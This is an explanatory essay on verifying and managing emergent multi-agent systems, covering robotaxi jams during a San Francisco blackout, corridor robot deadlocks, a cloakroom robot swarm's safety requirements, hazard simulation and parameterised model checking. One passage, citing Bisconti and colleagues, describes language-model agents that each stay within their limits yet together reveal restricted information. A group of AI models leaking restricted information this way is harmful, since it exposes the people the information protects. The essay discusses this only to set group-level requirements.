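# Verifying, visualising and managing the life cycle of emergent multi-agent systems in safety-critical applications

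## What makes an emergent multi-agent system hard to verify

An agent is a robot or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose behaviour can depend on one another, such as driverless cars at a junction or language models that pass work between them. We can describe such a system at the individual level, by what one agent does, or at the group level, by what all the agents do together. Emergent behaviour is group-level behaviour that comes from interactions between agents and is hard to predict from any one agent's rules. Someone still has to predict it in a safety-critical application, where a failure can injure or kill people.

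### Emergence in swarms, traffic and language models

Self-organisation, a term often used alongside emergence, means that a stable pattern forms without outside control. In *Ten Questions about Emergence*, Fromm says self-organisation concerns the boundary between a system and its environment, while emergence concerns the boundary between the members and the whole. He also distinguishes emergence from mere complexity. A system is complex if nobody has a full description of it. With emergence, people can describe the local rules but still cannot fully describe what the group does. Even an engineer who wrote every line of the agents' program may be unable to describe the group's behaviour fully.

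A swarm is a group of many simple, mostly identical agents that act on local information without central control. *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Independence in Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems* (Luo, Liao and Meyer, 2021) mentions robots with sensors that spread out to cover an area as well as possible, even when the designer does not know the area. No robot is programmed with the final layout. A swarm that stores and returns coats in a public cloakroom also works from local rules.

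On a Saturday in December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may first request a confirmation check. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested checks at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 829 Waymo cars in the outage area, 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, and an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled car stopped it on the way. The first two figures come from Waymo, and in 96% of the stoppages the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. The agency concedes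 that it is hard to separate the problems the cars caused from those the outage caused.

Each car followed a cautious rule that makes sense for one car, but the cars affected one another, first through the queue they shared and then through the road itself. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, particular cars may have to move before others can.

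Language-model agents can fail together even when they share a goal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, under which cars move right to let an emergency vehicle through, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. A vision model described road scenes to both, and each chose an action. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while base models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment is small, the models are old, and the experimenters chose conventions that clash, so the result does not estimate how often real teams fail. It does show that training each agent well for its own setting can make the pair perform worse together.

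### Verification, validation and the V-model

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that it is fit for its purpose in the real world. *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2012) uses the example of a delivery system to show why the two should be kept apart. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, makes it easy to require that the system *eventually* deliver a package. A system that delivered it next year would pass verification but be useless to the customer, who presumably wants the package reasonably soon. The requirement can also be too strong, because a key bridge may be out of use and delivery impossible, in which case a system that behaved sensibly would still fail verification.

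Engineers commonly arrange both activities in the V-model. They work down the left arm from requirements to design to implementation, dividing the system into parts and specifying each one. They then work up the right arm, testing in reverse order against the documents written on the left: each part against its specification, the assembled parts against the design, and the whole system against the requirements. Validation, with real users in real conditions, comes at the top.

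The scheme depends on a logical step that usually goes without mention. Write Φ for the requirement on the whole system and φ₁, …, φₙ for the specifications of its n parts. Tests of the parts count as evidence for the whole only if

φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ ⇒ Φ,

that is, only if parts that all meet their specifications must add up to a system that meets its requirement. In top-down development the designer derives the φs from Φ so that this holds. Luo and colleagues describe how developers of self-organising systems usually work in the opposite direction. They define the agents and their local rules first and examine the group's behaviour afterwards, mostly by building the system and seeing what happens.

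The requirement concerns the group (cover the area, keep the junction clear), but the programmer writes code for an individual agent, and nobody has shown that agents meeting their own specifications will together meet the group requirement. All the lower tests on the right arm can therefore pass without giving any evidence that the top one will. When the top test fails, engineers cannot trace the failure to a faulty part, because every part met its specification.

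### Two robots in a corridor

Even a very small system can show this. Robots share a corridor 10 metres long and too narrow for two of them to pass. They all run the same program, which has one rule: a robot drives towards its destination at 0.5 metres per second while the gap ahead is more than 1 metre, and otherwise stands still.

An engineer tests one robot in a corridor. When the corridor is empty, the robot reaches the far end in 20 seconds. It stops a metre short of a box and drives on once the engineer removes the box. When a person steps in front of it, it waits until the person has gone. The robot's rule is correct as collision avoidance, because a robot that follows it never drives into anything.

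Now robot A starts at the left end and robot B at the right end, each heading for the opposite end. The gap between them closes at 1 metre per second. After 9 seconds each has travelled 4.5 metres, the gap is 1 metre, and both stop. Nothing in the situation then changes, and the programs don't refer to the passing of time, so the rule gives "stand still" for both robots at every later moment. They have reached a fixed point, a state whose only successor is itself.

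A safety property rules out something bad, such as a collision, while a liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as each robot reaching its destination. Here the robots never collide, but they don't reach their destinations either. The individual tests did cover progress, but they only required a robot to drive on if the way clears. Both robots still meet that requirement. The way never clears because each robot blocks the other, and neither program makes a robot give way.

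*The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) proves that two robots steering for their goals under a collision-avoidance constraint can deadlock by approaching until they are exactly the safety margin apart and stopping there. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) adds that the robots and their goals then lie on one straight line. Such positions make up a vanishingly small part of all possible ones (a set of measure zero), so a random nudge can free the robots. This helps on an open floor, but in a corridor the walls block sideways movement and keep the robots in line. *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) reports "anecdotally" that deadlocks are most common in narrow corridors.

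No trial can last for ever, so researchers need a working definition of deadlock. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) counts robots as deadlocked when their control input stays at zero for some threshold, typically a few seconds, before they reach their goals. A physical trial can therefore find robots that have stopped, but showing that they will never start again requires reasoning about the program, as described above.

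Every remedy in this literature makes one robot behave differently from the other. The 2014 work on cluttered environments ranks the vehicles and gives the highest-ranked one priority in the corridor. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) has robots detect that they are approaching a bottleneck too symmetrically and change speed slightly, so that one clears it first. Luo and colleagues study a similar problem, in which two trains approach a one-train tunnel from opposite sides. Each train communicates how urgent its journey is, the more urgent train goes first, and in a tie the first train goes. In their logic, one can show that the trains guarantee safe passage if both follow their rules, but that neither can guarantee it alone. Because safe passage depends on both trains, no test of a single train could have established it.

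A robot also needs space to give way. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") describes a video from Austin in which a Waymo car met a robotaxi from its rival Zoox head-on in a street with parked cars on both sides. The Zoox backed up until a parked car blocked it, and the Waymo kept creeping after it, although there seemed to be space to pass. Both were still there when the video ended, and nobody has confirmed the cause. Two cars from the same operator can also get stuck. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes two Waymos that sat motionless at a junction until one turned right. These bystanders' clips are weak evidence of how often such standoffs happen, but the Austin clip suggests that the rule "the lower-ranked robot backs out" needs to account for what is behind that robot, which in a busy corridor may be a third robot.

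### Interactions, numbers, learning and reorganisation

The corridor contains just two robots with fixed programs, so it isolates the difficulty caused by interactions. Unit tests, code reviews and even a mathematical proof that one agent obeys its rule remain valid when agents interact, but they do not establish how the group will behave. Hammond and colleagues criticise developers for still building and testing AI systems in isolation when those systems will soon interact.

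An *unknown or changing number of agents* weakens evidence from tests with any fixed number. A trial with ten robots is evidence only about groups of ten, and in an open system, where agents may enter or leave during operation, the number can't be known in advance. Checking every group size separately soon becomes impractical because n robots with k possible states each have kⁿ joint states. With ten states per robot, five robots have 100,000 joint states and twenty have 10²⁰. Some group properties always hold once the number of agents reaches a certain level, called the emergence threshold, while others hold for small groups but fail as the group grows.

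The San Francisco backlog looks like a failure caused by growth. If N cars each send r requests an hour, and each request occupies one of c human operators for s hours, the queue can stay under control only while N·r·s is less than c. The fleet had grown, which raised N, and the blackout raised r for hundreds of cars in the same few hours. Waymo writes that its confirmation rule dates from early deployment and had been effective in smaller outages, but those outages provided evidence only for smaller values of N and r. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), so outsiders cannot work out how close to its limit the fleet runs. The company has since given its cars more information about power outages, which should lower r in the next blackout but may not help at other crowded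 events. KQED (2026) reported that on 4 July more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks and blocked it for hours.

*Learning* undermines evidence that engineers have already gathered. If an agent keeps learning in service, earlier test results apply to a version that is no longer running. Where several agents learn together, each is part of the others' environment, so an agent that has not changed may still face partners unlike any it met in testing. Hammond and colleagues identify credit assignment as a further problem, because when several agents are learning it can be unclear whose action caused a good or bad outcome. They raise it as an obstacle to training, but an accident investigator would face much the same problem. Learning that stops before release causes less difficulty, because the agent tested is the agent in use. Inspection is still difficult,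 since nobody can work out a trained network's behaviour by reading it, as they can with the corridor rule.

*Reorganisation* is a change that agents make to their own roles, links or division of work. It undermines evidence that depends on roles and communication links staying fixed. Luo and colleagues show that if a coalition of agents gets no input from agents outside it, an analyst can study that coalition alone, and so break a verification task that takes exponential time into smaller layers. Once one member starts to take input from an outsider, that argument no longer holds, even though no agent's program has changed. Reorganisation can also undermine a role-by-role hazard analysis, because a robot that engineers tested as a carrier may now be relaying messages for the others.

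### Two attitudes to emergence

Engineers disagree about whether emergence is desirable. Winikoff quotes Lou Mazzucchelli, who called systems with emergent behaviour "the equivalent of a specification that says 'surprise me'". On this view, more testing would not be enough, because there is nothing definite to test against. Winikoff counts agents' ability to deal with a range of situations among their strengths, but he uses the quotation to ask how anyone can be confident that such a system will work reasonably in all of them. He also repeats the judgement of a 2005 roadmap for the field that nobody had yet resolved the trade-off between adaptability and predictability, in theory or in practice.

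One argument for emergent systems is that a central controller is a single point of failure, and its designer has to foresee the situations it will meet. Many agents acting on local information can carry on when some of them break down, and can rearrange themselves when conditions change. For some of the systems Fromm has in mind, such as space probes too remote to manage manually, close central control is hardly possible anyway. Hammond and colleagues give robustness as one reason to assign several agents to a task, since if one fails, others might still succeed.

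Spare agents protect a group against faults that affect one agent at a time, but the San Francisco blackout affected hundreds of cars at once. They all had the same confirmation rule and met the same dark signals in the same hours, so an extra car would only have lengthened the queue. A swarm of identical robots has this weakness almost by definition.

Fromm doubts that novelty or surprise belongs in the definition of emergence, and thinks it is possible to say roughly which patterns a group will produce, though not exactly when. If that is right, a designer can leave the details to the agents and still set limits on the result. For example, the designer must specify that every robot gets through a corridor, and within what time, but does not need to know which robot will enter first. This requirement applies to the group and does not appear in any individual robot's specification.

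## Setting requirements and finding hazards for the whole group

A requirement on a group begins with a harm that somebody wants to prevent. Safety engineers call the harmful event an accident, and a system state that may lead to one a hazard. *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems* (Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly, 2008) gives the example of a car losing steering control, which is a hazard even if the car doesn't hit anything. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how often each will occur and how bad the consequences would be, and then write safety requirements to reduce the risk. Others can check such a requirement if it specifies a quantity, a limit and the conditions under which the limit applies.

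### The cloakroom swarm

In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) set requirements and identified hazards for a swarm of robots that runs a public cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests, as part of a wider process for assuring swarms. The robots collect jackets in small boxes, store them and bring them back, and they share the floor with people. Each robot has cameras and laser distance sensors, and uses short-range Bluetooth to detect roughly where its neighbours are and what they are doing. No robot has information about the whole room. The operator chooses the number of robots and their top speed.

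One possible harm is an injury from a fast robot. The hazard is a robot that hits things at speed, so the quantity to measure is the number of collisions above 0.5 metres per second, and the requirement is that the whole swarm has fewer than one of these in a day without faults. Another hazard is a room clogged with robots that have stopped. Here the quantity is the share of robots that have not moved for more than 10 seconds while outside the delivery site, and the limit is 10%. The main requirements on performance, adaptability and human safety each come in three versions:

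| Quantity, for the whole swarm | Without faults | With specified faults | At worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions above 0.5 m/s in a day | fewer than 1 | less than 0.1% more | fewer than 2 |
| Robots stationary outside the delivery site | under 10% | less than 10% more | under 20% |
| Approaches within 2 m of a person in 1,000 seconds | fewer than 10 | less than 10% more | fewer than 20 |

The specified faults are a complete loss of communication in 10% of the robots, or the failure of half the wheel motors in 50% of them. A large swarm will often contain a broken robot, so a limit that covers only fault-free operation would often not apply. A single limit loose enough for a half-broken swarm would permit poor behaviour in a healthy one. The middle version therefore requires gradual degradation, in which known faults make the group perform only slightly worse, and the last version sets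 the worst acceptable result.

Some of these limits are harder to use than they look. Collisions come in whole numbers, so "fewer than one" means none, and a 0.1% increase on zero is still zero. If the limit refers to a long-run average, testers would need an enormous amount of data. A count of N independent collisions varies by about √N through chance, so a 0.1% difference between two counts only begins to stand out from chance variation when each count reaches about two million. At one collision a day, that takes more than 5,000 years. The worst-case limit of fewer than two collisions a day is cruder, but testers can see when the swarm has broken it.

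The effect of the limit on stationary robots depends on the size of the swarm. In a group of five, one stationary robot is 20% of the swarm, which breaks even the worst-case limit. In a group of 100, nine robots may stand still, even if all nine are in the same doorway.

The human-safety requirements limit a robot's speed to less than 0.5 metres per second within 2 metres of a trained worker, and less than 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest. An engineer can check these limits with a single robot, but the limit on approaches applies to all the robots together. If 20 robots each come close to a person once in 1,000 seconds, the swarm breaks the limit although no robot has done anything unusual. This limit may also conflict with the swarm's job. If every handover brought a robot within 2 metres of a guest, the swarm could manage about 32 handovers an hour, and 10,000 guests would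 wait more than 300 hours for their coats. The cloakroom would need either a counter that keeps guests and robots apart or a different limit.

The environmental requirements are that the swarm must work with up to four objects (boxes and robots) per square metre, on slopes of up to 20 degrees, on dry floors, and over steps no higher than half a centimetre. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly point out that developers do not have to show that a system is safe everywhere, provided they know when it is unsafe and document the restriction. The restriction must still be realistic. For example, the cloakroom swarm may operate only where people carry devices that let the robots locate them, but a guest could easily leave her device in the jacket she hands in.

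### From one robot's fault to a group hazard

Abeywickrama and colleagues draw the path to a group hazard as a chain from one robot through its neighbours to the swarm, and warn that real sequences are more complicated. Suppose a robot stops in a gap between two stacks of boxes because half its wheels have failed. Its neighbours detect an obstacle and turn away, as programmed, and some turn into the paths of other robots, which also turn away. Robots carrying jackets can no longer get through the gap, and more robots stop behind them. More than 10% of the robots may now be stationary although only one has a fault, and the guests' way to the door may be blocked.

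A partial failure can be worse than a complete one. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a case that Winfield and Nembrini found in a swarm whose robots keep together by staying in radio contact. One robot could not turn its wheels but otherwise worked, and it held the whole swarm in place. If its radio had failed too, the others would presumably have left it behind. A hazard list that contains only "robot fails" would miss this, so analysts need to ask which functions fail and how neighbouring robots will respond to the ones that still work.

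The same reasoning affects how strict a limit on one agent should be. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) sets target probabilities for a search-and-rescue swarm over thinly populated land. The target is below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a collision involving several drones and below 10⁻⁷ for an uncontrolled crash of one drone. The limit for a single drone is strict even though few people are below, because a drone out of control may leave its permitted area or hit other drones in the fleet. Failure to find the missing person counts as minor, with a target of 10⁻³. That ranking makes sense for harm that the drones cause, but the rescue service would need a separate and probably stricter requirement for the search.

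Some group hazards involve no fault. Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, contrasts deterministic harm, such as a brake that overheats and fails to stop a robot, with emergent harm, where every robot may work as designed. The corridor deadlock was emergent. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, describe a similar possibility among language models: each model stays within its limits on restricted information, but their combined outputs reveal it. A rule for each model ("do not disclose the record") would not cover this, so the requirement has to apply to everything the group releases. Bisconti and colleagues also propose measuring quantities such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents. Their classification of these risks is conceptual, and they have not yet tested it in experiments.

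### Searching for hazards by simulation

Hazard identification often starts with safety engineers and people who know the application discussing what could go wrong. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly, two safety specialists and a doctor, did this for a proposed treatment with artificial platelets, tiny devices that would help blood to clot. They noticed that a single platelet might be able to handle some hazards but not others. For example, a platelet might detect by itself that it is in the wrong kind of tissue, and could then destroy itself. But an oversized clot is a state of many platelets, and no platelet can recognise it without information about the others. To remove it, the platelets would have to detect the clot and take it apart together, which is a further emergent behaviour that somebody would have to design and verify.

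However, people in a meeting can't work through thousands of combinations of events. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006), in *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, explored using a computer to search for them, with a military system as the example. As the 2008 paper describes the method, engineers first build a simulation of the agents and choose the accidents they care about, such as collisions between aircraft. They then list deviations, which are ways an agent may depart from its intended behaviour. To do this systematically, they apply five guide words to each of six parts of a general agent model, which gives up to 30 prompts for each type of agent.

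The computer runs the simulation with different combinations of deviations and records what happens. Twenty deviations that may each be present or absent give more than a million combinations, so the engineers assign each deviation a probability and skip any combination less likely than 10⁻¹¹ per hour. A learning program looks for rules that connect deviations with accidents, for example that aircraft 1 collides with aircraft 2 when aircraft 1 loses its radio. Such a rule leaves out the events in between, so a tracing tool works backwards from the accident through the recorded events to find a causal path. Engineers decide whether the path is plausible and, if it is, change the system.

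The probability cut-off can wrongly exclude combined failures that share a cause. Suppose two drones each lose their radio with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Multiplying the two figures gives 10⁻¹², so the computer skips the case. But the multiplication is valid only for independent failures, and one source of interference can silence both radios at once. An analyst should therefore enter shared causes as separate deviations.

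Another limitation is that the learned rules can include only deviations, so they cannot explain an accident that occurs when every agent behaves normally. To find such accidents, engineers also have to vary the starting positions and timing, and they have to rely on the tracing tool to explain them.

Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly report that the method found some interesting hazards in two case studies, one of them from industry, but they had not yet tried it in a real development project. They argue that a simulation is worthwhile if it finds one real hazard that other methods missed, even if it also produces false ones that engineers have to discard. This standard is reasonable for a tool used to search for hazards, but finding none is much weaker evidence that none exist, because a hazard may lie outside the runs or the model. Alexander and colleagues also worry that a detailed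 animation may give engineers a false sense of security. Hammond and colleagues call for open-ended simulations of AI agents for much the same purpose, together with studies of how well they match real deployments.

### When local goals stand in for the real one

Hazard analysis may show that a group misbehaves without showing why. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) traces the cause to the gap between what the designer wants from the group (Φ in the earlier notation) and the goals the agents receive. Agents usually cannot work from Φ directly, because they have only local information and nobody can calculate each agent's right action from the desired joint result. The designer therefore writes local specifications φ₁, …, φₙ as rewards and observations. Harmful emergence occurs when the group satisfies φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ but not Φ.

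A second gap arises when a programmer or a training process turns φᵢ into behaviour, since an agent may satisfy its specification only most of the time. Better training can narrow this gap, but it does not fix a φᵢ that was wrong from the start, and it may make matters worse by producing agents that pursue the wrong goal more reliably.

Altmann and colleagues demonstrate the problem in two gridworlds, simulated floors divided into squares. Two agents move one square at a time, lose one point per step and gain 50 for reaching a target. Some agents plan with a shortest-route method, while others learn by trial and error. The planners ignore each other, and the learners see only their own position and the nearest target's. The experimenters trained the learners separately and then put them together, as might happen with machines from different suppliers.

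In the first world, the agents have to collect coins arranged along a quarter circle in as few steps as possible. One agent starts equally far from the coins at either end. If it heads for the end nearer its partner, the partner reaches that coin and each one after it first, so the slower agent follows the faster one around and collects nothing. In the second world, the agents start in different rooms and must swap sides through one door. They are equally far from it, so they arrive together and block each other until the run ends after 30 steps.

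The experimenters kept the overall goal and changed the local ones. For the planners in the coin world, they made the cost of a step depend on the row, which broke the tie and sent the slower agent the other way. For the learners, they changed the distance measure so that a coin counts as further from an agent if the other agent is on the path to it. The agents then shared the coins. Both kinds of agent had shown the chasing behaviour in 15 of 20 random layouts, and the changes saved at least four steps on average across the 20.

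In the door world, the learners received an extra target that sent one of them on a short detour, and the pair finished in 13 steps on average. The planners received a map with uneven step costs, which delayed one of them, and they needed 16.8 steps. However, training in the door world succeeded in only six of ten attempts.

These experiments support the explanation of the failures better than they support the proposed fixes. Each adjustment fits a particular layout, and its designer had to see the failure first. A detour that separates two arrivals by two steps does not give the agents a rule for doors, so a third agent or a new starting position could bring the blockage back. Altmann and colleagues concede that their worlds are simple, and that the chase may return if two paths to a coin cross only just before it. They also assume that the designer knows Φ exactly, which seems optimistic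 given the cloakroom figures above. Still, a reviewer can use the framework to check which reward, rule or observation makes an individual agent respond to each part of the group requirement.

### From the fire-exit rule to a rule for each robot

This check can be applied to the cloakroom's fire exit. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) use a square test arena, 3.7 metres on each side. One corner has a red zone of 85 by 185 centimetres, surrounded by an amber zone 50 centimetres wide. No robot may ever enter the red zone, and no more than one may be in the amber zone at a time. The robots are 25 centimetres across. They wander at random until they find a carrier, then lift it and wander again until they reach the delivery area. They turn away from walls and one another.

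Nothing in that program refers to the exit. "Avoid other robots" concerns the distance between robots, while the exit rule concerns a robot's position in the room, so a robot alone in front of the door satisfies the avoidance rule. Avoidance can also cause a robot to break the exit rule, because a robot at the edge of the red zone may turn into it to get away from a neighbour. The zone covers 11% of the floor, so if five robots wandered evenly and independently over the arena, at least one would be in the zone about 46% of the time (1 − 0.885⁵). The robots do not spread out so evenly, but they broke the exit rule both in simulation and in physical trials.

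The red-zone rule is easy to divide among the robots. "No robot is ever in the red zone" means the same as "robot 1 is never in it, and robot 2 is never in it", and so on. So φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ implies Φ for any number of robots. Each robot still needs a way to recognise the zone. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest placing a Bluetooth beacon at the exit and programming the robots to steer away from it.

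The robot must also be able to stop in time. Its top speed is 2 metres per second, and the 2023 requirements cap acceleration at 4 (the table gives metres per second, evidently meaning per second squared). If the cap applies to braking as well, the stopping distance from top speed is v²/2a = 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres, which is the full width of the amber margin and leaves no room for reaction time or errors in position. From 0.5 metres per second, the robot needs only 3 centimetres. The local rule should therefore be to slow down before the amber zone and turn away from the red one.

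The amber rule is harder, because whether a robot may enter the zone depends on where the others are. "Enter if the zone looks empty" fails when two robots approach from different sides, both see an empty zone and both go in. The simplest local rule bans every robot from the amber zone. This is stricter than necessary, and the amber and red zones together cover 23% of this small arena, though they would cover much less of a large hall. Alternatively, the beacon could issue a single pass that a robot must hold to be in the zone. A robot with a broken radio would never receive the pass and would stay out, which fits the requirement about communication faults. A robot whose wheels failed inside the zone would keep the pass, so no other robot could enter.

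Both uses of the beacon create a new hazard, because the beacon can fail. If the robots treat its silence as "no exit nearby", the whole swarm stops applying the rule at once. If they treat silence as an order to stop, they all stop, perhaps across the route to the door. Someone has to choose between these outcomes and add beacon failure to the list of faults the swarm must tolerate.

### Finding what the requirements leave out

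People often discover that a set of requirements is incomplete when a system passes its tests but still does something they object to. In the cloakroom, robots could stay out of both coloured zones but form a ring just outside them, leaving the exit clear but impossible to reach. If the robots kept shuffling about, they would not count as stationary either. The 2023 paper lists blocked critical paths as a hazard, but its tables, which give only examples, contain no fire-exit rule. The 2024 paper adds a rule for the exit itself but not for the route to it. Neither paper gives a requirement for what the robots should do when the fire alarm sounds.

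Engineers can also find gaps when they build a model. In the first cloakroom simulation, a robot went from picking up a carrier to searching for the next one, with no state for dropping off the first. The verification engineers pointed this out and the designers added the state. Without it, nobody could have used the model to check a requirement about how long a delivery takes. Abeywickrama and colleagues now plan to have designers and verification engineers review the robots' states together before anyone writes the simulation.

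An expert in safety-critical systems reviewed the 2023 requirements, which were then tested in a three-dimensional simulation of a 4-by-4-metre laboratory. The simulation left out only the requirement that people carry location devices, so the human-safety rules rest partly on an untested assumption. Tests in a room of that size also provide little information about a crowd of thousands.

A reviewer can find some gaps by following the links in both directions. Every accident should have at least one hazard that leads to it, every hazard a requirement, and every requirement a local rule and a measurement. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly caught an omission this way. Their list of accidents for the artificial platelets included clots forming throughout the body, which is usually fatal, but none of their listed hazards could cause it. These links cannot reveal an accident that nobody has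 thought of, so the researchers recommend bringing in further specialists and updating the list throughout development and use.

They also insist that effort alone does not justify claiming the list is complete. If a system is too complicated or unfamiliar for anyone to make that claim convincingly, the developer may have to change the design until it can be analysed. For the cloakroom, this could mean storing the coats in a separate room with no public fire exit and passing them to guests over a counter.

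## Proving a property for any number of agents

A model checker is a program that examines every reachable state of a formal model to see whether a property holds. It can prove that the two corridor robots will never start moving again, provided that the model describes them correctly. Suppose an engineer divides the corridor into ten cells and has both robots advance one cell at a time until they are in neighbouring cells. The robots start in cells 1 and 10, and the program works out that the next states are (2, 9), (3, 8), (4, 7) and (5, 6). The only state that can follow (5, 6) is (5, 6) itself, so the search is complete after five states. The property "robot A eventually reaches cell 10" is false, and the program prints the five states as a counterexample, which the engineer can use to see what went wrong.

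### Writing a property in temporal logic

Engineers write such properties in temporal logic. Four operators cover most of what a swarm's designer needs:

| Formula | Plain reading | Cloakroom example |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p is always true | No robot is ever in the red zone |
| F p | p is eventually true | The robot eventually delivers the jacket |
| p U q | p stays true until q becomes true | The robot holds the carrier until it is in the delivery area |
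| P≤0.01 [F p] | The probability that p ever becomes true is at most 1% | A robot enters the red zone with a probability of at most 1% |

A robot that turns at random has many possible futures, so a formula must also specify which of them it covers. A means "in every possible run" and E means "in at least one". The order of nested operators matters. GF *connected* means that a robot is in radio contact infinitely often, though it may lose contact in between, whereas FG *connected* means that from some moment on it never loses contact.

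### State explosion

The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, which is usually called state explosion. Suppose a cloakroom robot is always in one of six states: searching for a carrier, lifting it, carrying it, setting it down, avoiding an obstacle or standing still. Five such robots have 6⁵ = 7,776 joint states, and twenty have 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A program that examined a million states a second would need about 116 years to check every joint state of the twenty robots.

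Many of these joint states differ only in which robot is in which state. If the robots are identical, an engineer can record only how many are in each state. There are C(n + 5, 5) ways to distribute n robots over six states, which gives 252 for five robots and 53,130 for twenty.

Counting loses the robots' identities. If three robots are carrying jackets now and three were a minute ago, the counts don't show whether they are the same three, so an engineer can't use them to check that a particular robot completes its delivery. The usual solution is to track one robot separately and count the rest. Because the robots are identical, whatever the engineer proves about the tracked robot is true of every other robot.

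Counting also discards the robots' positions, which matter for a rule about a fire exit. An engineer can include position in each robot's state, but the number of possible counts then grows again. On a grid of 25 cells, each robot has 6 × 25 = 150 states, and there are about 4.6 × 10²⁵ possible counts for twenty robots.

Symmetry reduction removes some of the states that differ only in position. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2019) describes each robot's position and direction relative to one reference robot. The grid wraps round, so a robot that leaves at one edge re-enters at the opposite one. A formation heading north in one part of the grid and the same formation heading east in another then count as a single state. With four directions and an m × m grid, this divides the number of states by up to 4m²,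 which is 256 on an 8 × 8 grid.

With three robots, symmetry reduction increased the largest grid that the team could check from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 and cut the time for a 6 × 6 grid from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes. With four robots, the full check did not finish within the five-day limit, although a search restricted to certain starting positions found a counterexample. Symmetry reduction therefore helps much more with larger grids than with more robots. Even a successful check proves the property only for the number of robots in the model.

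### One template, any number of copies

Parameterised verification means proving a property for every number of agents. The engineer writes one agent template, which lists the states an agent can be in, the actions available in each state and the state each action leads to. The engineer describes the environment separately, such as a traffic light or a nest where robots deposit food. S(n) is n copies of the template in that environment, and the engineer wants to know whether S(n) has the property for every n.

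Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that the general problem is undecidable, so no program can determine for every system whether a property holds for all numbers of agents. One way to see why is to treat the agents as a computer's memory, with each agent storing one symbol. If the agents can communicate freely enough, n of them can run any program that needs at most n symbols of memory. The property "the program never finishes" then holds for every n only if the program never finishes, and Turing showed that no general method can decide whether a program finishes.

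Researchers therefore restrict the systems or the properties, or accept a procedure that sometimes gives no answer. For example, Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems* (2013) leaves out the operator "in the next step" because it could be used in a formula to count the agents, which would make the problem undecidable again.

### Cutoffs

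A cutoff is a number of agents c for which

S(c) ⊨ φ if and only if S(n) ⊨ φ for every n ≥ c,

where ⊨ means "has the property" and φ may be any property in a chosen family. An engineer who has found a cutoff needs to check only the groups up to that size.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio demonstrate this with trains on circular tracks that all pass through one narrow tunnel. A train may enter only when the light is green. The light turns red when a train enters and green again when that train leaves. The requirement is that a train in the tunnel always *knows* that no other train is there. In this technical sense, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every reachable situation in which the agent's own state would be the same.

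The cutoff is two trains. The light always returns to green between one train's passage and the next, so a third train would meet no situation that the second had not. The software took under 0.1 seconds to confirm that the system has this structure and to check two trains. Checking larger groups directly took 128 seconds for 40 trains and 1,317 seconds for 60, and did not finish within an hour for 80.

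The single pass for the cloakroom's amber zone could work the same way. The beacon acts as the traffic light, and a check with two robots would cover any number of robots. The proof would assume that the beacon never issues a second pass, and it would not show that every robot eventually gets a turn.

Some systems have no cutoff, as Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove with a small artificial example. To restate it with robots, suppose a robot can make a trip only after another robot has parked for good. One robot in a group of n can then make at most n − 1 trips, so "no robot ever makes 50 trips" is true for groups of up to 50 and false for larger ones. For any proposed cutoff, some property of this kind changes from true to false just above it. But each of these properties stays false for all larger groups, so a single property may have a cutoff even when no cutoff works for every property.

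### Recording only which states are occupied

Even the counts grow with the size of the group. The method in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) covers all sizes at once by tracking a few robots exactly and recording only which states the others occupy, not how many are in each. With six states, there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible records for the other robots, whether there are twenty or a million.

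When a robot leaves a state, this record does not show whether it was the last one there, so the abstract model has to allow both. It therefore contains every run that a real group could have, along with some that are impossible. In one such impossible run, robots keep leaving a charging station forever, none comes back, and the station never empties.

If a property holds in every run of the abstract model, it holds for every group with more robots than the model tracks. If it fails, the failure may come from a run that no actual group could produce. The procedure then compares the abstract model with exact models of larger and larger groups until it finds a cutoff, but this search may never end.

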